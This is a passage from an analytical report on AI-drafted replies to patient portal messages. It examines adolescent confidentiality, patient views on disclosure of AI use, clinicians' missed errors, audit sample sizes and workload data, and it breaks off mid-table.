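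HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* (2025) describes one such test, which covered 75 conversations about adolescent health crises with 25 consumer chatbots. All the general assistants had a content policy on self-harm, compared with 46.7% of the companion chatbots, which are built to act as a friend or partner. This is mildly reassuring, because inbox agents use general models. But a policy doesn't guarantee a good reply, and a hospital's instructions can change what the model writes. No published test shows, for example, whether Emory's instruction against precautionary advice also removes crisis lines from replies.

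Empathy scores can't fill this gap. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, found that higher empathy ratings sometimes accompanied lower agreement with scientific consensus and more potential for harm. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, members of the public were most satisfied with AI replies to heart questions, while clinicians gave the highest marks for information and empathy to replies about hormone problems. The raters had not written the questions, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how a frightened patient would feel.

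Drafts also sometimes get the warmth wrong. Lee and colleagues at Ohio State found that some rapport-building phrases were inappropriate, inadequate or missing. But the draft for Caroline and the later one for Deborah were both warm enough, so a reviewer who assessed only empathy would probably have passed them.

### Who else reads the reply?

A kind and correct reply can still reveal a sensitive fact to the wrong person. US adolescents can consent to some kinds of care on their own and have certain rights to keep it private, so hospitals often set up separate portal accounts for the teenager and the parent, with different views of the record. These accounts protect the teenager's privacy only if parents use their own.

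Guardians often use adolescents' patient portal accounts. *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians* analyzed messages from 3,429 adolescent accounts at three institutions. Guardians had used more than half of the accounts that sent messages, more often for patients aged 13 to 14 than for those aged 17 to 18. Liang, Vedak and colleagues (2024), in *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access*, put the share of accounts used by guardians at 64% to 76%.

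Suppose a mother logs in as her 16-year-old daughter and asks whether the girl can take ibuprofen with her new migraine drug, topiramate. The software adds the daughter's medication list to the prompt. The list includes a contraceptive pill that she got in confidence, and topiramate can make some contraceptive pills less reliable. A good draft would warn the daughter about this if she had written, but the same warning would reveal to her mother that she takes the pill. Deleting the warning protects the secret but leaves the daughter at risk of pregnancy, so someone has to find a way to talk to her alone.

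Healio's *AI identified patient messages sent by proxies, but also broke confidentiality* (2024) reports that Tse and colleagues at Stanford had a language model answer 300 messages from the portal accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. Parents or other proxies had sent 71% of the messages, and the model recognized 76% of those as coming from a proxy. In two of its 300 replies, it gave a caregiver confidential information that the caregiver hadn't asked for.

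These were test replies, so the study recorded potential harm, and nothing was disclosed to a family. Two in 300 is 0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 2.4%. At that rate, a children's hospital that handled 1,000 such messages a week could expect about seven of these drafts before any clinician read them.

A model can identify parents much better when the prompt asks it to. Liang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 2,088 messages from adolescent accounts, with a prompt that asked it both to draft a reply and to identify the writer. It recognized 98.3% of guardians' messages. It also wrongly attributed about 11% of adolescents' own messages to guardians, so a hospital that acted on every flag would sometimes mistake a teenager for a parent. The researchers excluded non-English messages and used data from a single hospital system.

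Even perfect detection of who wrote a message would solve only part of the problem, because someone else may read the reply. For example, a girl may write from her own phone in the afternoon, and her father may open the reply that evening.

Adults share accounts too, and Liang and colleagues note that relatives and other care partners commonly log in with the patient's own details. The prompts at Groningen and Ohio State included future appointments. If a woman who plans to leave a violent husband asks when her next hospital appointment is, a helpful draft might list her knee check and her session with a domestic violence counselor, and her husband could read the reply if he uses her login. No published study seems to describe an AI draft that exposed an adult in this way, and nobody has measured the risk, but it is plausible because care partners already share logins and prompts already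 include appointments.

A breach of confidentiality may harm patients by deterring them from seeking care. Adolescents who doubt that a clinic will keep their information confidential tell clinicians less and may avoid sensitive care altogether, according to *Guiding Principles for Adolescent Web-Based Portal Access Policies*, which lists untreated infections, unplanned pregnancies and poor mental health among the possible results. Adolescents and caregivers interviewed for *Advice for Improving the Experience of Web-Based Patient Portals* wanted clinicians to keep confidential discussions out of shared notes. That would also keep the discussions out of an AI prompt built from those notes, but a prompt built from the medication list could still reveal them.

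### What patients want

Patients accept AI more readily for routine requests than for messages about illness. A 2026 survey of 1,185 patients, reported in TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?*, had them choose between a faster reply from AI and a slower one from a clinician.

| Type of message | Preference | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling or prescription refills | Faster AI reply | 57.4% |
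| General, nonmedical questions | Faster AI reply | 50.6% |
| New symptoms or treatment questions | Wait for a clinician | 63.1% |
| Mental health support | Hear directly from a therapist | 63.9% |

For mental health, 50.2% were also comfortable with AI messages that a therapist had reviewed, and 44.3% with AI alone. These answers overlap because a patient can prefer a therapist and still be comfortable with AI. The six-point gap is surprisingly small, given that hospitals rely on clinician review as their main safeguard, but it may partly reflect people who would accept either or neither.

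A hospital can't use these categories directly to decide which messages AI can safely draft replies to. Most patients would accept AI for refills, but Bob's refill request was for Percocet and called for a decision about an opioid. Deborah would probably have described her message as a question about medication. The survey's main choice also leaves out AI drafts that a clinician has checked, which are what an inbox agent usually offers.

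Interviews with 40 patients at one academic medical center came closer to this arrangement. Most thought that AI drafts could get them answers sooner, and nearly all insisted that a clinician review the drafts, according to TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages*. Many saw the portal as a way to get things done and didn't expect it to deepen their relationship with a doctor. But if a message involved uncertainty, anxiety or a worrying test result, many expected more care and reassurance from the clinician, and some wanted the clinician to write the reply or speak to them in person. Focus groups in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* also opposed letting AI replace a clinician in giving sensitive or high-stakes news.

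People's stated preferences can differ from how they rate the text they read. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, ran an experiment with 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke. Each person could rate replies to three invented messages: a refill request, a question about a side effect, and a question about a scan that might show cancer. AI wrote some of the replies and physicians wrote the others. Participants rated the AI replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale, and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt.

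Participants preferred the AI replies for the message about a possible cancer as well as for the refill request. However, physicians had checked the AI replies for accuracy, the participants weren't waiting for news of their own scans, and none of the messages involved suicide, abuse or grief.

### Telling patients that AI helped

The Duke experiment also tested disclosure. The researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply, told others that a computer had, and told the rest nothing. They assigned these labels regardless of who had really written the reply, so some people read a physician's words under an AI label. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower with an AI label than with a human one, and 0.09 points lower than with no label. When told that a computer had written the reply, 78% of participants were satisfied, compared with 82% when told it was a human and 81% when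 told nothing.

The penalty for an AI label was therefore less than half the advantage of the AI text. The penalty also didn't grow significantly with the seriousness of the topic, although Cavalier and colleagues had expected people to mind AI more in a message about cancer than in one about a refill. They acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect such an effect.

Their argument for disclosure, which doesn't depend on satisfaction, is that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that hiding it would add to the power clinicians already have over them. One serious objection is that a bare notice may mean little to a patient, while a full explanation of the technology and its risks could overwhelm her. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*, members of UC San Diego's AI committee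 also pointed out that clinicians use other shortcuts in their documentation and worried that a notice might alarm people. The triage team's reply to Caroline supports the comparison with shortcuts, because it reads like a template and came with no notice.

UC San Diego still chose to disclose, partly because an AI-assisted reply may not sound like the patient's usual doctor. Patients who notice may doubt whether other messages are genuine. It's unclear how often they would notice. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which patient advisors couldn't tell whether AI or a human had written 76% of messages, but the advisors had no long relationship with the supposed writer. A daughter who has known her doctor for ten years might recognize that he didn't write the reply about her mother's suicide attempt.

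The Duke figures can't settle this question, because they measure the reaction to a single labeled message. The stronger argument for disclosure is that patients who aren't told may find out later, perhaps after writing about something they had told nobody else. An experiment comparing the trust of patients who found out later with that of patients who knew from the start would be more informative. Until someone runs one, accepting a loss of about a tenth of a point is better than risking that discovery. California law already requires a notice on some AI-generated messages.

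The wording of the notice matters too. In a follow-up survey, 893 members of the Duke panel ranked five possible notices, and a third put the same one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That would mislead a patient if the software wrote the reply and Dr. T. changed two words. UC San Diego's notice is more exact about the software, but the clinician's review it promises would help someone in Deborah's position only if the clinician noticed that the draft never asked about suicide.

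## Do clinicians catch the errors before sending?

Hospitals rely on clinicians' review to catch every error described so far, from a missed blood clot to an invented vaccination. In the most direct test of that review, physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors researchers had planted in drafts. The test was small and took place outside a real clinic. In real clinics, clinicians ignore most of the drafts they get. Based on current figures, ignoring drafts probably keeps more faulty ones from reaching patients than correcting them does.

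### Four planted errors

Biro and colleagues published the test in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each received 18 patient messages with AI drafts. In a simulated exercise, they edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics lists. The table's last column adds what each error could plausibly do to a real patient.

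| Error in the draft | Type | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| A typo in a drug name | False statement | Confusion, or the wrong drug if nobody notices |
| Outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination | False statement | A missed or badly timed dose |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Omission | A delay in which the clot could reach the lung |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis mistaken for a stomach bug | Omission | A delay in treating an illness that can kill |

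Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix each error properly (epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025). Seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four more must have edited each draft without properly fixing the error, so an edit doesn't prove that the clinician checked the content.

The average physician missed 66.6% of the errors, and only one of the 20 corrected all four. That physician may have been unusually careful or just lucky. If all 20 had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one would catch all four.

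Physicians missed the dangerous omissions about as often as the factual errors. Of the 20 physicians, 15 missed the child's ketoacidosis, and the overall average implies about 13 misses for each of the other errors. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, concludes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. The simulation included only two errors of each kind, so it can't confirm or refute this, but it gives no sign that physicians were more alert to the errors that could kill someone.

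After the exercise, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% called them trustworthy, 75% thought them safe to use and 70% thought them accurate. But 22% of the drafts contained an error, and the physicians had missed most of those errors. Their trust is therefore understandable, but it is poor evidence that the drafts were safe. A hospital that surveys its staff about an inbox agent could get equally good scores because its staff had missed errors too.

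### How far the result can be trusted

The sample is small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 43% to 82%. For the ketoacidosis, which 15 missed, it is 53% to 89%. The 80 chances to catch an error were not independent, because the same 20 physicians read the same four drafts. Other errors could be much easier or harder to catch.

The worked example of expected harm assumed that clinicians miss 67% of the serious faults in the drafts they use, which is close to the simulation's average. If they missed 43%, the 20 faulty drafts in that example would lead to 9 faulty messages instead of 13, and at 89% they would lead to 18. The uncertainty is wide, but even at 43% clinicians would often let serious errors through.

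All 20 physicians saw the drafts, so the study had no comparison group answering the same messages without AI. Some doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis anyway, since the clinicians in the Dartmouth study rarely asked about symptoms in their replies. The 67% therefore measures how often errors got past physicians. The AI's contribution is probably smaller for the missed diagnoses, but it may be larger for the typo, since few doctors would have misspelled the drug the same way on their own.

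Errors were also much more common in the simulation than serious errors probably are in practice. A physician who had just corrected one draft may have read the next more carefully, so the real miss rate could be higher. But the simulation's miss rate could also be too high, because no real child would suffer from a careless reply, and a doctor who knew the family might have remembered that the child's brother has diabetes.

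Review works better for some other kinds of text. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who dictates a note already knows what it should say, so a wrong word stands out. But when she answers a patient's message, she may read the software's draft before she has worked out her own answer.

Doctors also made substantial corrections in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a study of g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews a patient and then drafts a clinical note and a message. Primary care doctors reviewed both drafts in simulated cases and indicated that, on average, 40% of sections needed edits likely to matter clinically. Their changes included adding advice to seek more urgent care and removing invented content. They made both changes about as often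 when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or other doctors, rather than g-AMIE, had interviewed the patient.

Doctors accepted g-AMIE's message, edited where necessary, in 93.3% of cases. The study counted the edits they made, not the faults they overlooked, so this figure isn't a safety rate. It does suggest that doctors correct more when supervising the software is their whole task, which it isn't for a physician with 40 messages to answer between appointments.

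### Why errors get past a careful reader

Automation bias can lead a physician to accept a false statement, such as outdated vaccine advice, because she trusts the software. She may also fail to look for a danger the draft doesn't mention, because she takes the omission as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Anchoring can affect even a physician who distrusts the software, because she reads the draft before forming her own view. Ketoacidosis and a virus can both make a child vomit and complain of stomach pain. Once the draft has suggested a virus, those symptoms seem explained, and a remark that the child is always thirsty may seem minor. Medical Economics also lists confirmation bias, in which the physician assumes that the draft agrees with her own judgement. The Boston study found signs of anchoring too.

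A real draft from UCHealth, a large health system in Colorado, shows how this could happen with a reasonable answer. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who wrote about "knuckle swallow" in the morning and asked what to do. The model correctly interpreted "swallow" as swelling and took a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis from the last clinic note. Its draft suggested continuing the medication, doing gentle hand exercises and applying a warm compress.

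English and colleagues present this draft as a success, and its explanation is probably right. But a single hot, red knuckle could mean an infection, which needs different and faster treatment. A nurse writing her own reply might ask how many knuckles are swollen, but this draft makes that question seem already answered.

A separate problem is that rare faults can lower vigilance. Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians in the simulation may have become less watchful because most of the drafts were sound. Serious faults are probably much rarer in practice. Suppose a nurse uses ten drafts a day, and one draft in 1,000 contains a serious fault. She would get a faulty draft about once every 100 working days. If she missed two-thirds of the faults, she would notice one about every 300 working days, or less than once a year.

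A clinician would reasonably conclude from her own experience that the drafts are almost always safe. She would also hear little about the errors she missed. A patient who became seriously ill might go to another hospital, where nobody would know that she had sent him AI-drafted advice to rest at home.

The simulation can't separate these causes from one another or from tiredness and overwork. A trial could do so by randomly giving physicians a correct draft, a faulty draft or no draft for the same message. Comparing physicians given a faulty draft with those given none would show how much the draft misled them. Varying the share of faulty drafts between groups would show how much their rarity matters.

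### Drafts that clinicians ignore

In live clinics, clinicians don't use most drafts at all, though studies count use in different ways.

| Hospital and period | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UCHealth, September 2023 to March 2024 | Drafts used, out of all drafts written | 12% (2,596 of 21,323) |
| NYU Langone, October 2023 to August 2024 | Overall use by 75 health professionals | 19.4% |
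| Groningen, March to June 2024 | Replies that physicians started from a draft | 58% (529 of 919) |
| Groningen, same period | Replies started from a draft, with a word match of at least 10% | 25% (227 of 919) |

In more than half of the replies counted in Groningen's 58%, the physician kept almost nothing of the draft, so the figure may overstate how widely drafts were used. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that some physicians clicked on the draft when they meant to start from a blank reply.

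The NYU figure comes from *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), which also found that 80% of the messages with drafts received no response. The 19.4% is more likely a share of replies than of all drafts, because otherwise clinicians would have used a draft for nearly every reply they sent. If it is a share of replies, clinicians used only about 4% of all drafts.

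Low use protects patients because unused drafts don't reach them. In the worked example, clinicians leave 80 seriously faulty drafts unused and correct only about 7. This comparison assumes that clinicians use faulty drafts as often as good ones, and that those who ignore a draft don't copy its mistake into their own replies.

As drafts become more appealing, clinicians use more of them, and more errors can reach patients. NYU Langone raised use from 12% to 20% by refining its prompts. If the fault rate and the care in checking stayed the same, that increase would produce two-thirds more faulty messages. The fault rate would have to fall by 40% to keep the number steady. A prompt that makes drafts shorter and more natural could easily raise use without making the content safer.

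Low use of drafts is weak evidence of how well clinicians check the ones they do use. They may reject a draft because it is too long, sounds unlike them or answers the wrong question. Some messages need no reply, and some clinicians may never look at the drafts. Researchers in a study at Columbia University's medical center suggested that the extra mental effort of reviewing drafts may have discouraged people from using them, according to TechTarget. Clinicians who avoid drafts for that reason haven't necessarily found anything wrong with them.

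A rejected draft may contain a useful warning. At UCHealth, a patient reported a thin, yellowish liquid trickling steadily from the left nostril. The draft mentioned sinus infection and allergies but also raised the possibility of a leak of fluid from around the brain, and told the patient to come in as soon as possible. English and colleagues judged this clinically irrelevant outside a neurosurgery clinic. They may be right, since such leaks are rare, but thin fluid from one nostril is a recognised sign of one. If a nurse deleted the draft as overcautious, the hospital would count it as unused, just as it would a draft with an invented test result.

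The choice of which drafts to use also changes the miss rate. Suppose physicians read 100 faulty drafts, notice the fault in 33 and discard all of those. They see no fault in the other 67 and use a fifth of them, or about 13. All 13 go out with the fault, so the miss rate among used drafts is 100%, even though these physicians are as alert as the ones in the simulation. An audit of used drafts alone would make their review look useless because it would leave out the 33 faulty drafts they discarded, which an audit of all drafts would count.

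Stanford's records weakly suggest that clinicians filter out wrong names in this way, but not incorrect guidelines. If the pattern is real, the drafts they keep will contain fewer obvious mistakes, and a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be plausible.

Nurses may also trust the drafts more than doctors do. In the UCHealth survey, 8 of 12 nurses agreed that the tool carried minimal risk of giving incorrect information, compared with 12 of 43 physicians and other clinicians. English and colleagues suggest that doctors may receive more complex messages, which are harder for the model, so nurses' greater trust could be justified. But that trust could also lead nurses to check the drafts less, and they are often the first to read a message about a new symptom.

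### What an edit can show

Clinicians edit most of the drafts they use. Guo and colleagues found that drafts in live pilots almost always needed edits before sending. At UCHealth, only 5 of 43 clinicians agreed that significant edits were rarely needed. In the Groningen replies that had at least a 10% word match with the draft, physicians typically changed about 18% of the words.

Some of these edits improve the medical advice. One patient in Groningen had recently had norovirus and asked about sending in a stool sample. The draft correctly said that the virus can stay in the stool for three weeks and suggested waiting that long, but it didn't mention why the clinic wanted the sample. The physician noticed that the sample was for calprotectin, a marker of gut inflammation, and therefore advised waiting four weeks and explained what the clinic might do if the value came back high.

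Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues compared the words of drafts and sent replies but did not count clinical errors in either, so their data can't support their conclusion that the tool was safe to use. They based that conclusion on the high use of drafts and the varied edits, but a physician could rewrite half of a draft to make it friendlier and leave a wrong dose in place.

Many studies measure editing by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the draft into the sent reply. By this measure, removing a long paragraph about healthy eating is a bigger edit than adding "please come in today" to the reply about the swollen calf, even though the addition might save the woman's life and the removal may make no difference to her health. In the simulation, too, at least four physicians edited each faulty draft without fixing its error.

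UCHealth's drafts, like the sample draft from UC San Diego, include a notice of human editing before anyone has edited them. UCHealth's notice reads "Automatically generated and then edited by", followed by a person's name. If the clinician sends the draft unchanged, the patient reads that someone edited the message when nobody did.

A study by Poursoltan and colleagues describes editing in more detail. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) reports that messages about clinical interpretation, such as what a test result means, took physicians the most time per message. Scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so frequent.

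This can happen even if each scheduling edit is quick. Suppose a physician corrects 40 appointment details in a week at 20 seconds each, and three clinical interpretations at two minutes each. She spends over 13 minutes on appointments and only 6 on clinical interpretations. Her 43 edits might look like close clinical supervision, although 40 of them had nothing to do with diagnosis or treatment.

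Physicians spent more time on each clinical message, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that they put more work into the replies where a mistake is likely to matter. But time spent on an interpretation doesn't show whether they got it right. They may also have spent no time on messages whose drafts looked correct, and those drafts caused the trouble in the simulation.

### Does checking get worse over time?

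No published study seems to have shown that clinicians reviewing AI-drafted messages miss a larger share of faults over time (review erosion). The simulation can't show this, because each physician took part only once. A clinic whose miss rate rises from 20% to 40% has review erosion, even though it still catches a larger share of faults than a clinic whose miss rate stays at 67%.

Clinicians may check drafts less carefully over time, because each harmless draft may increase their trust in the software and because checking takes time. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health professionals who use generative AI for documentation, notes that verification and editing take up some of the time that drafting saves. A busy clinician can get that time back by checking less.

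Experience could also improve checking. A nurse who has learned that the software can't process photographs may check for that problem when a patient attaches one. She could then review drafts faster and still catch more errors, so shorter review times would not prove that she had become careless.

The NYU Langone study tracked how often clinicians used drafts over about 11 months, but not how many errors they caught. The closest data on edits over time come from *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, a controlled but non-randomized trial of clinical documentation. Physicians who started using AI went from an average of 1.36 revisions to 1.26, while the average in a comparison group without AI fell from 1.27 to 1.23. The difference between these declines was not statistically significant.

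The trial's researchers took the fall among AI users to mean that their documents needed fewer revisions, but less careful review would also have lowered the count. A hospital that counted corrections to message drafts to check whether review was becoming less careful would have the same problem, as a hypothetical set of 1,000 used drafts shows.

| Situation | Faulty drafts | Miss rate | Faults corrected | Faulty messages sent |
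|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| A year later, after the drafts improve | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| A year later, after checking gets worse | 100 | 75% | 25 | 75 |

In both versions of the later year, the hospital would see corrections fall from 50 to 25, but patients would receive three times as many faulty messages in one as in the other. To know which had happened, the hospital would need to count the faults independently, for example by having a second clinician compare a random sample of drafts with the chart every few months.

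If clinicians already miss 67% of serious faults when they start using AI drafts, the number of faulty messages they send would rise by only half if they later stopped checking completely. The number would triple if they used 60% of drafts instead of 20%, with the same fault rate and the same care in checking.

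## Does the volume of messages hide failures?

Comparing a random sample of drafts with patients' charts is probably the best way to count faults, but even a careful sample can miss rare ones. A health system may produce 100,000 drafts in the time it takes to audit 300, so a fault missing from those 300 can still reach many patients.

"Volume masking" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term, for two related problems. Good averages can hide rare serious faults, and faster handling can hide growing demand and review work. The first problem follows from simple arithmetic, but the evidence for the second is patchier, and some of the argument is conjecture.

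### What a clean audit can rule out

Suppose reviewers score 1,000 drafts from 1 to 5 and the average is 4.5. If one of those drafts could kill a patient and scores 1 instead of 4.5, the average falls by less than 0.004. A monthly report that rounds to one decimal place would still show 4.5.

Counting serious faults separately avoids this problem, but the sample has to be large. If a share p of all drafts contains a serious fault, the chance that a random sample of n drafts contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. If auditors check 300 drafts and find no serious faults, the fault rate could still be close to 1%, or 1,000 in every 100,000 drafts. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 audited drafts with no serious faults.

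| True rate of serious faults | Faulty drafts per 100,000 | Chance that 300 audits find none | Chance that 3,000 audits find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 5% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 100 | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 97% | 74% |

If 0.1% of a hospital's drafts were seriously faulty, an audit of 300 drafts would find none of them about three times in four. If its agent drafted replies to 8,000 requests a day, the number Emory receives, about eight of those drafts would be seriously faulty.

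Even 3,000 audits may be too few. If a hospital's true fault rate were 1 in 2,000, half the 1 in 1,000 limit it wants to prove, it would find at least one fault 78% of the time. With one fault in the sample, it would need about 4,700 drafts to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. Reviewers also overlook faults. If they caught only a third, as physicians did in the simulation with planted errors, 300 audits that found no faults would provide about as much evidence as 100 by reviewers who missed nothing, and the upper limit on the fault rate would rise from 1% to 3%. An auditor with the chart open should do better, but probably won't catch everything.

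Random audits also contain few urgent messages. If 1% of messages are urgent, a sample of 3,000 includes about 30. Even if all 30 drafts are clean, the fault rate in replies to urgent messages could still be near 10%. Targeted audits can fix this by sampling more of the risky messages.

Auditing 3,000 drafts at five minutes each would take 250 hours. The result would apply only to the model and prompt that produced those drafts, but few hospitals are likely to repeat the audit every time either one changes.

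### Edit distance and thumbs-up ratings

Guo and colleagues found that studies of live pilots commonly used edit distance and message length. Software can calculate both for every reply without a reviewer, but neither reflects what the words mean.

Suppose a woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks how to take methotrexate, which patients with this illness take once a week. In the AI's 100-word draft reply, the dose is 15 mg once a day, which could kill her. Correcting "day" to "week" changes one word, so the edit distance is 1% of the draft. If her doctor misses the error and sends the draft unchanged, the edit distance is zero, and a hospital that treats light editing as a sign of quality would record the draft as perfect.

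*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* includes a real exchange that also involved a dose. A patient who had lost weight on a prescription drug wrote that the pharmacy had the 1.75 mg dose available. The draft offered to write a new prescription for that dose, though it also recommended an appointment to discuss the change. The physician removed the offer, explained that she was worried about the strength because the pharmacy had said it could not be split, and asked what the patient thought about the risk of side effects. She kept more than half of the draft, mostly the pleasantries. The draft had 160 words and her reply had 173, so comparing their lengths would make it look as if little had changed. The edit distance would have been smaller if she had left the offer in.

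Edit distance can still show whether drafts save typing. Dartmouth's estimate that the best model might save 26% of editing is useful for that purpose, but it isn't evidence of safety.

A thumbs-up button has a similar weakness, because a doctor who misses the methotrexate error has no reason to rate the draft badly. Ratings also combine complaints of very different importance. UC San Diego asked physicians how likely they were to recommend the drafts, from 0 to 10. One who gave a 9 or 10 still described a "worry about inaccuracies that I may miss due to busy workload". One who gave 6 or less complained that the messages were too nice and wordy. Another in that group said that the drafts always recommended an appointment, while many of the clinic's patients needed urgent help. Averaging these scores would hide the difference between wordiness and possible danger, and the worried physician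 would count as a satisfied user.

### One instruction, many patients

Mistakes by individual clinicians tend to be scattered. One nurse may misremember what to do about a missed tablet while her colleagues give the right advice. But a mistake in an agent's instructions can affect every draft that uses them. For example, Emory's snippet of April 2026, an instruction to leave out precautionary advice by default, could change many drafts, whether or not it has harmed anyone. The effect could also begin quickly, since on one day in January 2024, UC San Diego's drafts appeared an average of 55 seconds after the patient's message arrived.

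Suppose a snippet contains outdated advice about missed doses of an epilepsy drug, and 100 of a hospital's 100,000 drafts use it. The fault appears in only 0.1% of all drafts, but in every draft for patients who ask that question. A random audit of 300 drafts has a 74% chance of including none of the faulty ones. If the hospital added the snippet in April, an audit of March's drafts could not find the fault.

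Repetition might also make the mistake harder to notice. A nurse who has seen the same advice in five drafts may take it for the clinic's policy. This is conjecture, since the four errors in the simulation were all different.

A shared mistake is easier to correct than scattered ones, because one change to the snippet fixes all later drafts. But to warn patients who have already received the advice, the hospital must know which drafts used the snippet and whether clinicians sent them. No published study of portal drafts seems to describe one faulty instruction harming a large group of patients. The way hospitals build prompts makes this possible, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

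### More messages, unevenly spread

Patients now write to their clinicians far more often than they did before drafting tools existed. In the largest count, researchers at NYU Langone Health analyzed records from 2,067 hospitals and 47,100 clinics that use Epic. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports that patient-written messages per active patient rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, from 0.99 to 2.50 a year. The number of active patients in the data also grew, from 94 million to 140 million. Together, these increases imply nearly four times as many messages, though some of the new patients probably came from hospitals that switched to Epic.

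The messages mostly added to other work instead of replacing it. Office visits per patient rose by 17% over the same period, while phone calls fell by only 6%. A hospital could therefore cut the time spent on each message and still have busier clinicians. If a clinician's messages rise by 153% and each takes 30% less time, her total time on messages still rises by 77%.

Messages are also spread unevenly, which averages hide. TechTarget's *Patient portal messages yield up to 2.6 hours of after-hours work* describes a study in which 5% of patients at UCSF, a San Francisco health system, sent 52.8% of the messages in 2022. Nationally, primary care physicians received an average of 19.9 requests for medical advice a week, but the median was 9.6 and the busiest quarter received 53.3.

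Physicians in that busiest quarter spent 2.6 more hours a week on the record after work than those with the fewest messages, and physicians in the second-lowest quarter spent 1.95 more. The busiest group received over five times as many messages as the second-lowest group but spent only about 40 more minutes a week on after-hours work. The busiest physicians may have staff who answer many of the messages, or may do more of the work during the day. They may also spend less time on each message, in which case the clinicians who see the most drafts have the least time to check each one. These figures can't show which explanation is right.

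### The time it takes to read drafts

NYU Langone's drafting tool wrote a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so a clinician who opened a message that needed no reply could find a draft to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* traced this extra reading through audit logs, the medical record software's time-stamped lists of users' actions.

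According to NYU Tandon, clinicians started from a draft about a fifth of the time, and their median response time was 331 seconds when they did and 355 when they wrote from scratch. But the researchers estimated that reading a draft along with the patient's message takes 135% more time than reading the message alone. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes them as saying they couldn't be certain whether clinicians read the drafts that went unused.

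A rough calculation shows how easily the time saved could disappear. Suppose reading a patient's message takes 26 seconds, the median in one UC San Diego group before it received drafts. Reading the draft would then add about 35 seconds. If clinicians answer 20 of 100 messages and use the draft for four of them, they save 96 seconds. Reading three of the other 96 drafts would take 105 seconds and cancel that saving. This is only an illustration because it mixes figures from two hospitals, but it explains why the NYU team suggested drafting replies only for selected messages.

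UC San Diego had measured reading and writing time directly in 2023. It randomly gave 25 volunteers immediate access to drafts and 27 others access three weeks later, and compared both groups with 70 physicians in the same departments who didn't take part. The team examined 10,679 replies. With access to drafts, reading time rose by 21.8% and replies became 17.9% longer. Writing time per reply fell by 5.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

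The researchers designed the trial to detect a 20% cut in the time spent answering messages. The 95% confidence interval for writing time ran from 16.6% shorter to 6.2% longer, so a cut of that size is unlikely. The effects were small in absolute terms. In the group that received drafts first, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds, and by the end median writing time had fallen from 70 to 65 seconds.

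These results may miss much of the review work. The team measured reading time only for messages that received a reply, so time spent reading a draft and then closing the message without replying didn't count. The trial also lasted only six weeks and used drafts from 2023. Shorter drafts from newer models might take less time to read.

The 21.8% increase in reading time is much smaller than NYU's 135%. If both figures are about right, physicians may have read about one draft in six in full, or skimmed most of them. This is speculative because the hospitals and methods differed. A small increase isn't necessarily good, since it could mean that clinicians barely looked at the drafts.

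Clinicians may feel better off even when they save no time. Guo and colleagues found that many clinicians thought AI drafts reduced their burden, although measured time savings were inconsistent. The relief could be real, because editing a kind draft may be less tiring than starting from a blank page. But a survey of how strained clinicians feel can't show whether they have less work.

### Why drafts can look faster while patients wait longer

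TechTarget reports that reply turnaround at Columbia University's medical center was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft, but 8.6% longer overall after the center introduced Epic's drafting tool in December 2024. According to Yesil (2026), in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time*, researchers there analyzed 983,154 first responses that 1,542 clinicians sent between March 2023 and May 2025.

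Both results can be true if clinicians use drafts mainly for easy messages. Suppose a hospital receives 100 messages, half of them easy, and the tool delays every reply by an hour.

| Messages | Number | Wait before the tool | Wait after the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, clinician uses the draft | 20 | 7 hours | 8 hours |
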